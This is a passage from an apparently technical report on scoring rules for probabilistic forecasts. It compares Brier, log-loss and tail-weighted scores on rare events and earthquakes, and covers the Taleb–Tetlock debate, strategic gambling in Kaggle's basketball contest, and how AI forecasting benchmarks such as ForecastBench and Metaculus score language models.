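| Setting | Brier score, Nemotron | Brier score, gpt-oss | Log score against the market, Nemotron | Log score against the market, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.882 | 0.896 | −1.516 | −1.378 |
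| Archive | 0.695 | 0.699 | −0.743 | −0.594 |
| Archive and notes | 0.688 | 0.696 | −0.720 | −0.584 |

The log-score gap is about 0.14 each time, while the standard deviation between repeats is 0.02 to 0.05. With the archive, the Brier gaps are smaller than the variation between repeats. So the two models are roughly level on the Brier score but clearly separated on the log score.

A few very bad misses would be enough to make the two scores rank the models differently. Suppose that on 3% of forecasts, Nemotron gave the actual outcome no chance and gpt-oss gave it 10%. With the probability floor of 0.001 that Ye and colleagues use, this would worsen Nemotron's log score by 0.14 relative to gpt-oss's, but its Brier score by only about 0.01, which small advantages on other forecasts could easily cancel.

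Unreadable answers were replaced with equal probabilities, which complicates the comparison. With no tools, 9% of Nemotron's answers were unreadable and none of gpt-oss's were. Equal probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.771, better than either model's average without tools, so the replacement improved Nemotron's score. If the unreadable answers fell on typical questions, Nemotron's readable ones averaged about 0.893, almost the same as gpt-oss's 0.896. With the archive, 18–19% of each model's answers were unreadable, and the log-score gap was as large as before.

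### How close is close?

Even a larger test can fail to separate models with similar scores. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models yes/no questions from Polymarket without access to news or search. On about 1,500 questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Three of the four paired differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1. A difference of 0.004 was too small to detect.

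The study reports only the Brier score, so it can't show a reversal between metrics, but it does indicate how often to expect one. If a leaderboard lists several models from one family, the true differences between them may well be too small for the test to measure, and two metrics will then order them differently by chance.

Sample size also affects the rankings, because some scoring rules need more data than others before their averages settle. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that predict from tables of data, ranked 51 models on 47 metrics with the datasets capped at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000 rows. The rankings correlated highly across the four sizes, with minor changes that the paper attributes to differences in how quickly the rules converge. This suggests that rankings on the typical metric are fairly stable across these sizes, but it is weaker evidence about the −2/3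 mean, which can depend on one or two forecasts even in a large test.

### Measured agreement elsewhere

Older comparisons in other fields gave mixed results. Machete summarises two, including a 2007 study in which Bickel found that the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores ranked competing forecasts differently, but did not find out why. Bickel preferred the log score, partly because it leads forecasters who are risk-averse about their scores to stray least from their true beliefs.

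Boero and colleagues (2011) found that the quadratic score, the log score and the ranked probability score gave similar rankings of two sets of UK inflation forecasts, one from the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the other from a survey of outside forecasters. The ranked probability score is the counterpart of the CRPS for forecasts divided into bins, and it gives credit for near misses. It distinguished between individual outside forecasters better than the quadratic score did, and Boero and colleagues attributed this to the credit for near misses.

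The two findings don't conflict, because Bickel ranked many forecasts, while Boero and colleagues' main comparison had only two sets, and rankings of two can agree by luck. Merkle and Steyvers showed more generally in 2013 that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites this result as a reason not to use scoring rules to compare the calibration of models. Another reason it gives is that a complex model can earn a low loss by being accurate and still be badly calibrated.

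More recent papers measure the agreement directly. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) proposes a way to correct a classifier's probabilities separately for different groups of cases, and it calculates rank correlations between metrics for models of six sizes. Averaged over the sizes, they are:

| Metrics compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Calibration error and Brier score | 0.94 |
| Log-loss and Brier score | 0.88 |
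| Calibration error and accuracy | −0.83 |
| Log-loss and accuracy | −0.70 |
| Log-loss and AUC | −0.50 |
| Calibration error and AUC | −0.22 |

(The negative signs are as they should be, since a good model has a low loss and a high accuracy.)

Even with a correlation of 0.88, the two metrics would disagree about how to rank roughly 15% of pairs if they behaved like correlated bell curves. That is well above the 3.5% in Ye and colleagues' results and below the third in Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs.

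How closely calibration error agrees with the Brier score varies between studies. Here it agrees more closely than the log-loss does. In Turtel and colleagues' main table it agrees much less closely, at 0.66 against 0.94 for the log-loss. A plausible explanation is that calibration error tracks the Brier score when the models differ mainly in calibration, but not when they also differ in how well they tell events apart.

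*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared scoring rules for forecasts of a number by standardising each model's scores within each dataset and correlating the rules across all combinations of model and dataset. Rules that use the forecast's probability density, such as the log-loss, correlated more strongly with one another than with energy-based rules, such as the CRPS. This is consistent with the previous section, where the COVID-19 forecasters ranked differently under the log-loss and the CRPS.

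The rules agree more easily when the question is whether a model beats a crude baseline. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) predicts which brands a language model will name in its answers. The test, fixed in advance, required the main predictor to beat three simple baselines on both the Brier score and the log-loss in each of four rounds. It passed every round, so the two metrics agreed on all twelve comparisons. Requiring both adds almost no computation and prevents researchers from choosing the more favourable metric afterwards.

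### Metrics that are not proper disagree more

Benchmarks report the Brier score alongside accuracy more often than alongside the log-loss. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it search and reason. Its appendix defines the log-loss and the average log-loss over the worst tenth of questions, the second because an overall average "can hide catastrophic single-question losses". The main results table omits both and gives accuracy, the Brier score and a version of AUC that measures how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

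The systems fall into four groups by language model, and no system ranks first on all three of these metrics in its group. Across all 23 systems, the rank correlation between accuracy and the Brier score is only about 0.34. The system with the highest accuracy, 73.8%, is tied for twelfth on the Brier score.

Small samples are part of the reason the rankings disagree. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests that the test had 256 multiple-choice questions. The best and worst systems would then be eleven correct answers apart. Accuracy changes in steps of one answer, whereas the Brier score changes with every probability.

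Their appendix also has a case in which one model's rank changes sharply. Before the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Francis Halzen, Chen and colleagues collected forecasts from their own system, Branchus, and several rivals. They scored each forecast with a Brier score summed over the named candidates, and also recorded the probability given to the actual result, which was the probability of "other" for forecasters who had not named Halzen. On a single event, ranking by this probability is the same as ranking by log-loss, apart from some averaging over repeats.

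Of the eight forecasters with both figures, GPT-6 Pro came last on the Brier score (1.317) but second on the probability given to the actual result (41%). The Brier score penalised it for putting 28% on one wrong favourite, the physicist John Pendry, and gave no credit for the probability it put on "other", which was not a named candidate. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came first on both measures. This is only one prize, but when there are many possible outcomes, rankings can swap like this without a near-tie, because log-loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed.

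### The −2/3 mean on language models

Turtel et al., Ye et al. and Chen et al. each report or define several metrics, but not the −2/3 mean. None of the applications described earlier involved a language model either. We therefore don't know how the −2/3 mean would rank language-model forecasters, although it could be computed from the stored probabilities without new model runs.

The floor would again matter a great deal. Turtel and colleagues limit probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and under the −2/3 mean one forecast that gave the actual outcome 0.1% weighs as much as 71 that gave it 60%. The order of their six models would probably depend on how often each reached the limit when it was wrong. If extreme misses are what separates gpt-oss from Nemotron, gpt-oss would probably win by a wider margin than it does on the log-loss.

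## Can an average score show how a model handles rare disasters?

An average score shows only faintly how a model handles rare disasters, because rare events have little effect on the average even when the model foresees every one of them. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hundred questions, half of them toss-ups and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate has an average Brier score of 0.149. Perfect foresight on all fifty rare-event questions would lower it to 0.125. Another forecaster who states the base rate for the rare events, but cuts the Brier score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, does better with an average of 0.099.

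The rival's gain is sizeable, since it requires calibrated forecasts of about 82% or 18% on questions that others consider toss-ups. But a forecaster with much less skill on the toss-ups could gain as much as one who foresees all fifty rare events. The table shows how confident a calibrated forecaster must be on the fifty toss-ups to match that gain.

| Base rate of the rare events | Needed on the toss-ups, Brier score | Needed on the toss-ups, log-loss |
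|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 1% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 56% |

The log-loss rewards predicting rare events more than the Brier score does. But when those events have a one in a thousand chance, doing slightly better than guessing on 50/50 events still improves the average score as much as predicting every disaster. An evaluator can prevent this by reporting scores for rare events separately, in groups fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. The remaining problem is that very few disasters will occur in the rare group.

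### How many cases it takes

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% in every case. One model predicts 0.1% and another predicts 0.01%, a tenfold understatement that could ruin an insurer. The first model's log-loss is lower by ln(10), or 2.303, when the event happens and higher by 0.0009 when it doesn't.

1. The average gap per case is 0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.0009, or about 0.0014 in the honest model's favour.
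2. The gap varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.073, nearly all of it due to whether the event happens.
3. The standard error of an average over N cases is 0.073/√N. A common convention treats a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which requires N = (1.96 × 0.073 / 0.0014)², or roughly 10,000 cases.

With the Brier score, the average gap is 0.00000081 and its standard deviation is 0.000057, so the same calculation gives about 19,000 cases. The earlier sample would contain only about ten actual events, and this one about nineteen. Both sample sizes are minimums, because the expected gap only just reaches the threshold. A real test of either size would reach it about half the time, and an evaluator who wanted an 80% chance would need about twice as many cases.

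Smaller tests can favour the worse model. A test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no event, and then the model that understates the risk scores better under every strictly proper rule.

A harsher scoring rule can't extract more information from the same cases. Each model gives the same forecast in every case, so the difference between their average scores depends on the data only through the number of events. The rule determines how many events are needed for the higher forecast to score better. The next table gives that number for 10,000 cases, and the chance that the worse model scores better.

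| Rule | Events needed for 0.1% to beat 0.01% | Wrong ranking if the truth is 0.1% | Wrong ranking if the truth is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 6 | 6.7% | 0.06% |
| Log-loss | 4 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Proper −2/3 rule | 3 | 0.3% | 8.0% |

When the evidence is unclear, the Brier score favours the model that understates the risk, while the proper −2/3 rule favours the model that overstates it. The log-loss has the lowest sum of the two error rates, at 2.9%.

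The robustness metric needs fewer cases, about 3,900, to separate the two models. But it does so because it is biased towards higher forecasts of rare events, so a model that forecasts 1% would also outrank one that forecasts the true probability of 0.1%.

### Forecasting earthquakes

Seismologists work with probabilities this small. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares scores at a true probability of 0.1%. They chose that value because it is similar to an estimate, made in the days before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, of the chance of a strong shock near where it struck.

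When the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, because zero is only 0.1 percentage points from the truth. A forecast four times too high scores better on log-loss than one a thousand times too low, but worse on the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues suggest using the log-loss for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

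Their main target was a third score, the parimutuel gambling score. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs forecasting experiments around the world, had used it to rank models. It had practical attractions. It could cope with forecasts that left some regions blank, and a few low-probability events could not dominate it as they can dominate the log-loss. Each forecaster bets on every cell of a map, and the reward is

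(her probability for what happened) / (the forecasters' average probability for it) − 1.

The rewards in each cell add up to zero. The score is proper with two forecasters, because the expected reward is proportional to the difference between their Brier scores, but it is not proper with three or more. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, and three forecasters give 0.1%, 0.3% and zero. The average forecast is 0.133%, which is too high, so lower forecasts earn higher expected rewards. The forecaster who says an earthquake is impossible can expect a reward of 0.00033 per cell, four times the 0.00008 expected by the forecaster who gives the true chance.

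Evaluators had also used the score to compare each model with a reference model, and this fails in the same way. If the reference gives a probability of 0.4% when the truth is 0.1%, a model scores best on average by forecasting zero. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often each method would pick the right model from 10,000 cells when one model gives the true 0.1% and the other gives a third of that. The evaluator could decline to choose if the evidence was too weak.

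| Score | Picks the true model | Picks the understating model | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log-loss | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Gambling score, against a reference of 0.5% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The proper scores usually don't show which model is better, which fits the earlier calculation that detecting a threefold error takes about 25,000 cases with the log-loss and 35,000 with the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any data come in, whether the expected number of events could be enough to separate the models. This check takes almost no effort, and many evaluations of rare risks would fail it.

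### Why grading only the disasters goes wrong

When disasters are rare, the public often judges forecasters only by whether they saw the disasters coming and ignores the thousands of quiet cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

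*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem with grading forecasts only on the cases where disaster struck. If p is the forecast probability of disaster, the penalty in those cases is (1 − p)² or −ln(p). Both are zero at p = 100%, so the best strategy is to predict disaster with certainty every day. Forecasters who give honest warnings of 0.1% or 5% will score worse than someone who does this.

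A milder version has the same flaw. Suppose the evaluator keeps every case but counts those with a disaster k times as heavily. If the true chance is q, the best report under any strictly proper rule becomes

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If disasters are weighted 100 times as heavily as other outcomes (k = 100), a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.1%. Weighting by outcome therefore makes a proper scoring rule improper.

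Lerch and colleagues also show the effect by simulating forecasts of a number that is the sum of a signal and noise, with the noise twice as variable as the signal. One forecaster knows the signal. Another ignores it and always gives the number's overall bell curve. An extremist knows the signal but always shifts the forecast up by 2.5, or 2.5 times the number's overall standard deviation. The scores are averages over 10,000 draws, and lower is better.

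| Forecaster | Log-loss, all cases | Log-loss, highest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but easily scores best on the extreme cases. This effect fades when the signal is strong, because the well-informed forecaster then predicts most extremes. It is most harmful for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

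The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model whose parameters and volatility could change over time scored best across all quarters, but it scored worse than a simpler model with constant volatility on the quarters with the lowest growth. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible because forecasting further ahead should be harder.

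### Scores weighted towards the tail

The remedy is to weight the questions instead of the outcomes. A tail-weighted version of the CRPS keeps only its yes/no questions about high levels, such as whether more than 50 millimetres of rain will fall, or gives them more weight. Every day still counts towards the score, including the dry ones, so a forecaster who keeps predicting floods is penalised for the false alarms. This score, shown in the last column of the table above, restores the right order. In the economic data, it mostly ranked the flexible model first again.

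The censored likelihood score adapts the log-loss to focus on outcomes above a chosen level. If the outcome exceeds that level, the forecaster gets the usual log-loss. Otherwise, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the total probability she gave to outcomes that don't exceed it. For yes/no questions, the equivalent is a threshold weight concentrated near zero, as in the proper −2/3 rule.

The tail-weighted scores are proper, but they do little to make up for the shortage of data. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score could detect that one of two models was wrong. When one of the models was exactly right, the ordinary log-loss did about as well as the tail-weighted scores, or better. They trace this to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified models uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data. The difference in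 log-loss is the logarithm of that ratio. This is also why the log-loss had the smallest total error in the table for 10,000 cases.

They then built an experiment meant to favour the tail-weighted scores. It used 100 observations and two models that differed only in one tail, neither of them exactly right. When the truth had the heavy tail, the weighted scores did worse as the level rose. Once the level is above the largest observation, the score depends only on how much probability each model gives the region above it, and the model that gives less scores better. So even a score that emphasises disasters favours the model that gives them less probability if the sample contains none, as with the 1,000 cases with no event.

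Buchweitz and colleagues found that the ordinary CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow. They note that the tail-weighted CRPS can favour forecasts that are either too narrow or too wide, depending on the weight.

### What no score can see

Even unlimited data would leave some questions about disasters unanswered. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that no score can reward a forecaster for correctly stating the worst possible outcome.

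1. Suppose the worst loss a factory can suffer is £1 million while a certain valve works and £100 million if it fails. If the valve can fail at all, the true answer is £100 million, however unlikely the failure.
2. A score that rewards the truth must therefore prefer the answer "£1 million" when the chance of failure is exactly zero, and "£100 million" for every chance above zero.
3. The expected score is an average over the two situations, weighted by the chance of failure, so it changes smoothly with that chance. If "£1 million" is strictly better at zero, it must still be better at some tiny chance above zero.

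The same proof covers the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of scorable quantities is enough to work out either one.

Even when forecasters report their whole distribution, an average score can't reliably show how they handle rare disasters. For any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast with a completely different tail can provably come as close as you like to the best expected score. With the log-loss, a forecaster who wrongly adds a one-in-a-million chance of a vastly larger loss worsens her expected score by at most about 0.000001 per case. If she instead ignores a disastrous situation that arises with probability λ, her expected score worsens by at most λ times the extra penalty she would suffer if that situation were certain.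 Only an infinite penalty escapes this limit, such as the one the log-loss gives when an event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not apply to a question with a fixed level, such as "Will the loss exceed £10 million?", because any strictly proper rule can identify that probability given enough cases. Brehmer and Strokorb add that people usually need the tail index only to work out something less extreme, such as the loss that will be exceeded one year in a hundred, and scores for that exist. The limit still stands, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, from March 2026, lists it among its limitations, along with the large samples that rare events require.

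### Taleb's objection and the reply

A forecaster could get every yes/no probability right and still be ruined. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who says the market will probably go up but bets that it will fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it will probably rise, but holding it loses 2.3% on average.

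The formal argument compares two quantities for a loss X and a high level K: the probability that X exceeds K, and the average size of X when it does. With thin tails, such as a bell curve's, losses beyond a high K are barely larger than K, so the probability says nearly everything. With a power law, where the chance of exceeding K falls in proportion to K^(−α), the average loss beyond K is

K × α / (α − 1).

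Taleb uses α = 1.15 in one illustration, which makes the average loss in a disaster 7.7 times K. A forecaster who doubles the true probability of a disaster but assumes a loss of K looks alarmist on a calibration chart, yet still underestimates the expected loss almost fourfold. The multiplier is very sensitive to α, falling to 4.3 at α = 1.3. A forecaster's record on yes/no questions about a single threshold doesn't show which value of α is right.

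Asking about more thresholds (K, 10K, 100K and 1,000K) helps only partly. With α = 1.15, about 35% of the expected loss from events beyond K comes from those beyond 1,000K. Taleb concludes that there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" to make a yes/no forecast about. He compares such a forecast to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill".

Taleb and co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies that the research never aimed to estimate tail risks. US intelligence agencies had sponsored the forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' answers to short-term questions, and the organisers chose events to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%. On those questions, the superforecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors'.

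Tetlock and colleagues argue that stressing how severe a disaster would be doesn't remove the need to estimate its probability. Taleb's side accepts that some warnings are frivolous, but separating these from serious ones requires judging how likely each threatened disaster is. Without that judgement, anybody with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues therefore say that forecasters should improve the trade-off between missed events and false alarms, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer events. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of all events, ordinary forecasters raise false alarms on 31% of non-events and superforecasters on 16%.

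They concede that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. For wars that kill millions, they would ask for whole distributions instead of yes/no answers, and use scores such as the log-loss, which severely penalise giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and say that tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

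The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. A good tournament record is evidence of skill on events of middling probability, and both sides accept that it proves little about rare, extreme events. Even if the skill did carry over to those events, Taleb's point about size would hold, so anyone who will bear the losses needs forecasts of how large they may be.

### Reporting the tail directly

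An evaluator can also look at a model's worst results instead of averaging all of them. Common summaries are the single worst log-loss, a high quantile of the log-loss (such as the level that only 5% of cases exceed), and the average of the worst 5%. The example has 1,000 questions and three models, each of which assigns 90% probability to the actual outcome except on its bad cases.

- Model P gives 0.1% to the outcome on 10 questions.
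- Model Q gives 10% on 60 questions.
- Model R gives one in a million on a single question.

| Model | Average log-loss | Worst case | 95% quantile | Average of the worst 5% | Robustness metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.173 | 6.9 | 0.105 | 1.47 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.237 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| R | 0.119 | 13.8 | 0.105 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Lower is better in every column except the last. Q ranks first and R last on the worst case and the robustness metric, while R ranks first and Q last on the average log-loss and the average of the worst 5%. The quantile doesn't distinguish P from R, because it isn't affected by anything that happens in fewer than 5% of cases.

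The 95% quantile of the losses can reward a model for ignoring rare risks. If every question carries a 3% risk, a model that always says 0% gets a perfect quantile of zero, while it makes the worst possible error on about three questions in a hundred. Scoring by the worst single loss instead rewards excessive caution, because once a test is large enough to contain a miss, a model can best limit its worst loss by saying 50% to everything. The worst loss also tends to grow with the size of the test, so it can't be compared between tests of different sizes. If a model ever gave 0% to something that happened, its worst loss is just the loss at the probability floor.

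The average of the worst 5% lies between these extremes. It uses the size of every bad miss and depends on more than one case, fifty of them here. But it too is improper. If all the questions carry the same small risk, it rewards a model for reporting twenty times that risk, up to 50%, so a model whose actual estimate is 1% scores best by reporting 20%. This happens because averaging the worst 5% is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight the cases, as in the robustness metric, except that this adversary can multiply the weight of any case by up to twenty without penalty.

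Financial regulators call the last two summaries value at risk and expected shortfall, and banks forecast them for their own losses. Scoring such a forecast is a separate task, for which the theoretical results are more favourable. Proper scores exist for a high quantile. Expected shortfall has none by itself, but Brehmer and Strokorb cite a 2016 proof by Fissler and Ziegel that a score can reward an honest forecast of it if the bank also forecasts the matching quantile. The worst possible loss has no such score, even if the bank forecasts other quantities alongside it.

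## What do contests and AI forecasting benchmarks reward?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Contest entrants usually want to finish first, though, and the best strategy for that can be quite different. One well-documented example is a yearly contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to predict the US college basketball tournament.

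### Kaggle's basketball contest

The first contest, in 2014, paid the winner $15,000. Its organisers, Glickman and Sonas, describe the rules in *Introduction to the NCAA men’s basketball prediction methods issue* (2015). Before the tournament, entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, 2,278 in all. Kaggle scored the 63 games of the main knockout by average log-loss. The contest drew 243 teams of forecasters, each with up to two sets of predictions. The winners scored 0.5295 and the next four teams between 0.53 and 0.55. Predicting 50% for every game would have scored 0.693.

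The winners were two statisticians, Lopez and Matthews. In a later critique, Lopez attributed their victory largely to luck. He wrote that even with the true probabilities, they would more likely have finished outside the top ten than inside it. He is fairly sure that they mistyped Ohio State as Ohio, which gave a good team a mediocre rating just before it lost in an upset. They also came first only because Kaggle disqualified someone who had submitted many entries.

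Sixty-three games are too few to rank good forecasters reliably. Suppose the favourite has a 70% chance of winning each game. One forecaster predicts 70% every time, and a rival is always off by five percentage points. Over 63 games, the better forecaster gets the better Brier score only about two times in three. She would need about 900 games to get the better score 95% of the time.

The disqualified entrant had exploited the log-loss by submitting the same predictions many times, changing one game in each copy to give an upset a probability of 100%. One copy predicted that Mercer would beat Duke, and Mercer won. An entrant who gave Mercer 5% had a loss of 3.0 on that game, while the copy had a loss of zero. Averaged over 63 games, the difference is 0.048, more than twice the gap between first and fifth place.

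Lopez estimated that predicting one first-round upset with certainty would have raised his team's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. He and Matthews decided against it, but other teams did gamble. One of them, BAYZ, picked upsets and finished third in 2016, but was in or heading for the bottom 15 in each of the next two years. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341, listed "gamble more" among the lessons of that year's contest and noted that most of the top and bottom teams had gambled.

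Lopez and Matthews also used their second entry to gamble on the final. Both entries used the same model, except that one gave teams from one half of the draw a 100% chance of winning the final and the other gave the same chance to teams from the other half. One entry was therefore certain to predict the final exactly right. In Lopez's simulations, this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest.

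Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, designed his entry to finish near the top. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he describes simulating both the tournament and his rivals' submissions 10,000 times. He drew many pairs of entries from his model and submitted the pair that reached the top five most often.

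### Does a bounded score remove the incentive?

Lopez blamed both the log-loss and the prize structure. He suggested asking for each game's winning margin, ideally with a standard deviation, so that a two-point win would no longer count the same as a rout. In 2023 Kaggle still asked for win probabilities but scored them with the Brier score, according to *The Competition*, a classroom exercise that gives no reason for the choice. The 2024 contest asked for predicted brackets instead of probabilities, and by 2026 Kaggle was using the Brier score again.

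The Brier score changes the gamble less than one might expect. The table compares an entrant who gives an underdog a 100% chance with one who honestly gives it 5%. Values are multiples of each rule's penalty for a 50% forecast.

| | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the underdog wins | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Cost if the favourite wins | no limit without a floor | 4.0 |

The gain from gambling shrinks by about a sixth, while the penalty for a failed gamble falls from potentially infinite to modest. Someone who cares only about the prize ignores that penalty anyway, because 30th place pays the same as last. Someone who also wants a respectable finish has more reason to gamble under the Brier score than before. *The Competition* therefore still shows students how to enter a South Florida win over Marquette as certain.

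A contest's prize creates an incentive to exaggerate forecasts. For example, two entrants with one match left both believe that the home side has a 55% chance of winning, and one trails the other by 0.1 in total Brier score. If both forecast 55%, she cannot catch up. If she forecasts 100% instead and the home side wins, she gains 0.20 on the leader and takes the prize, so her chance of winning the contest rises from zero to 55%. Under log-loss, she would gain 0.60 and have the same 55% chance.

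MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, describes the opposite temptation in a football tournament at the University of York. He was leading with a few games to go, so he protected his lead by submitting much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance. This prevents late changes like his, but it doesn't stop gambling, as Kaggle collected every forecast before the first game and still attracted gamblers. He also recommends making rewards proportional to a proper score, which keeps forecasters honest, whereas a bonus for passing a threshold, such as finishing first, does not.

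A contestant's chance of winning also depends on how many others make similar predictions. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, estimated his chance as the probability that his predictions were accurate divided by the density of competitors near him. Suppose one game with a 5% underdog decides a contest among 243 people. If 238 people back the favourite, each of them has a 0.4% chance of winning, while each of the five who back the underdog has a 1% chance. Backing the underdog gives a better chance of winning until about twelve people do it, whatever the scoring rule.

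Kaggle entrants tend to submit similar forecasts. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) presents a method for turning bookmakers' odds into probabilities, which is acknowledged in more than 100 medal-winning solutions. In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, adamwlev argues that forecasts near the average entry therefore reduce the chance of a top-five prize, even when they match the true odds.

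LaRock came 21st of 3,485 entries in the 2026 contest, with a Brier score of 0.1204. LaRock (2026), *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, argues that adjusting a model's forecasts to allow for upsets always worsens the score on average. That is correct if the model's probabilities are right, and it doesn't contradict Lopez, because such an adjustment can still raise the chance of coming first.

Two rule changes have probably helped. The 2026 score averages the men's and women's tournaments, which doubles the number of games. Only one submission now counts, according to the *Kaggle Submission Guide* (2026), so nobody can cover both outcomes of the final with separate submissions. But even over 126 games, the better forecaster in the earlier example would beat her rival only about 73% of the time.

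### How three AI benchmarks score forecasts

AI developers also compete for rank, because topping a leaderboard brings publicity and customers. Three of the main forecasting benchmarks each use a different score.

| Benchmark | Score | Worst penalty for one yes/no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | 1, before the adjustment |
| Metaculus bot tournaments | Logarithm of the forecaster's probability relative to other forecasters' | No limit in the formula |
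| Prophet Arena | Brier score | 1 |
| Prophet Arena | Return on $1 bets | The $1 stake |

In each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute sets 500 yes/no questions. Half are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket, and half are "dataset questions" that software generates from sources such as economic statistics. The two halves count equally.

Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so the benchmark has to allow for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore

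average of [(forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²],

and a negative result beats the market. The published index is

(1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100,

where C is the average difficulty of the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, documents these steps from the benchmark's public code. Subtracting the market's score does not affect honesty, because the forecaster cannot change it. The square root brings in only the small distortion that the Brier Index has.

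The adjusted score barely measures how well a model forecasts unlikely events. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the true chance on all of these were 2% and a model said 0.2%, the tenfold error would worsen its average adjusted score by only 0.00016, about a hundredth of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In August, Dominus put the scores on those questions at 76.6 for Cassi AI's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

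**Metaculus.** The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots and compares the best of them with a team of ten professional forecasters. Its head-to-head score for a yes/no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

The peer score, which ranks the bots, averages this comparison over all of a forecaster's rivals. It is proper because the rivals' forecasts only add a constant to her log score. The gambling score used for earthquakes is not proper because it divides by the rivals' average.

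A single catastrophic error loses many points here. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the professionals give it 10%, the bots lose 230 points. In the spring 2026 comparison, which covered 99 questions, that one miss would have moved the average by 2.3 points, more than the professionals' whole lead of 1.25, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the lead had been 20 points. A 20-point lead means that the professionals gave the actual outcomes about 22% more probability than the bots in relative terms, such as 61% instead of 50%, while a 1.25-point lead means only about 1.3% more.

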